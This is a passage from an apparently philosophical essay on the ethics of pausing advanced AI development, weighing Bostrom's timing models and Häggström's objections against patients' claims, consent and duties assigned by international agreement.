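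In a more detailed version of the model, researchers reduce the risk fastest just after they finish a system, because they can then study it directly. For many starting points, the best plan is to pause at that stage for some months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The halt in the delay case comes at this stage, so his analysis favours that halt more than a ban on research, though he would probably object to fixing its length at two years in advance. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing them and to wait longer if it fails.

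Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Governments might impose a pause too early, drive the work into less cautious countries, or never lift the pause. Many people could live much longer if the launch goes well.

O'Neill's objection doesn't affect this argument. She denies that people have rights to goods that nobody in particular has to supply. Bostrom claims that people would live longer on average under one schedule than under another, which could be true even if nobody owed anyone anything.

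But opponents of a slowdown who give up the language of rights also lose most of what made the charge attractive. They can no longer say that the halt wronged the patient, or that anyone owes her family compensation. They also have to accept any halt that would save more lives than it loses, including the one in the invented example, where 100,000 patients die so that 150,000 other people can be expected to live.

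Bostrom does consider giving some patients extra weight. If policy gives priority to the worst off, many of whom are old, sick or poor, the best launch date comes sooner. This priority works much like the weight w, and it applies even if nobody owes the patients a cure. But poor and sick people whom an accident would kill have the same priority, so giving priority to the worst off doesn't always favour an earlier launch.

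The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He objects first to counting only people who are alive now, because he cares about future generations and Bostrom's earlier work emphasized them. Bostrom acknowledges showing in 2003 that even a very long delay could be best if it made extinction less likely and future people counted too. Häggström doesn't think calling the exclusion of future people a limitation of the paper excuses it. He suspects that Bostrom could promote a dangerous conclusion and then say it merely follows from one way of looking at the problem.

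Häggström also complains that Bostrom counts people's well-being while largely ignoring what they want. He guesses that ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the guess is reasonable. Bostrom does partly allow for caution, though much less than Häggström wants, by assuming that each extra year adds less value to a life that is already long. In one set of results, where the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this assumption changes the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years.

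Häggström's most serious complaint for a discussion of rights is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which he considers excessive, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Majority support would make the decision more democratic, but the minority who refused would still have their claims.

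Häggström is less fair when he describes the paper as a case for rushing ahead. He points out that immediate launch is sometimes best in Bostrom's models even at a 95 percent risk. In the basic timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this happens only if safety research makes no progress, and Bostrom's summary recommends being ready to pause before full deployment. But Häggström also fears that politicians will take the calculations literally, and the 97 percent figure is easier to remember than its conditions.

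### When somebody does owe the benefit

The patient's position would be different if, before the halt, someone had been assigned a duty to help her. Suppose her country and the developer's country had agreed that the developer must give all public hospitals in both countries access to its new system by 1 January, and that patients could sue if it didn't. If the regulator then halted the system in November because of the danger, the developer would face a real conflict of duties, since it couldn't give the hospitals access without endangering the public.

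The developer now has both duties, so a rule that puts assigned duties first no longer settles which one comes first. The agreement would also rule out some of the developer's excuses for withholding the system from hospitals, such as that they pay less than advertisers. But the developer could still cite the danger as a reason, unless the two governments had considered that specific danger and decided that hospitals should have the system anyway.

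The patient's claim would not automatically outweigh the public's. Thomson thinks that the strength of a claim doesn't depend on its source, so a claim based on an agreement is no stronger than any other claim to something equally important. If the patients' claims and the public's received the same extra weight, the weights would cancel again, and a halt that averted 150,000 deaths but resulted in 100,000 others would still be justified.

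However, the patient would now be entitled to something even if the halt was right. The developer should ask the hospitals to agree to a delay if it can, offer them an older system in the meantime, and compensate patients for losing access. The compensation wouldn't cover the loss of a cure, because the agreement never promised one.

The two governments could also prevent the conflict by requiring access only to systems that a regulator has cleared, much as the Pandemic Agreement's vaccine share covers only safe products. The halt would then infringe no claim to access, but a regulator could keep patients waiting by never finishing its tests. To prevent that, the agreement could give the regulator a duty to patients to finish testing within six months, unless it published evidence that it needed longer. If the regulator published no such evidence, the patient could say that it had wronged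 her when it missed the deadline.
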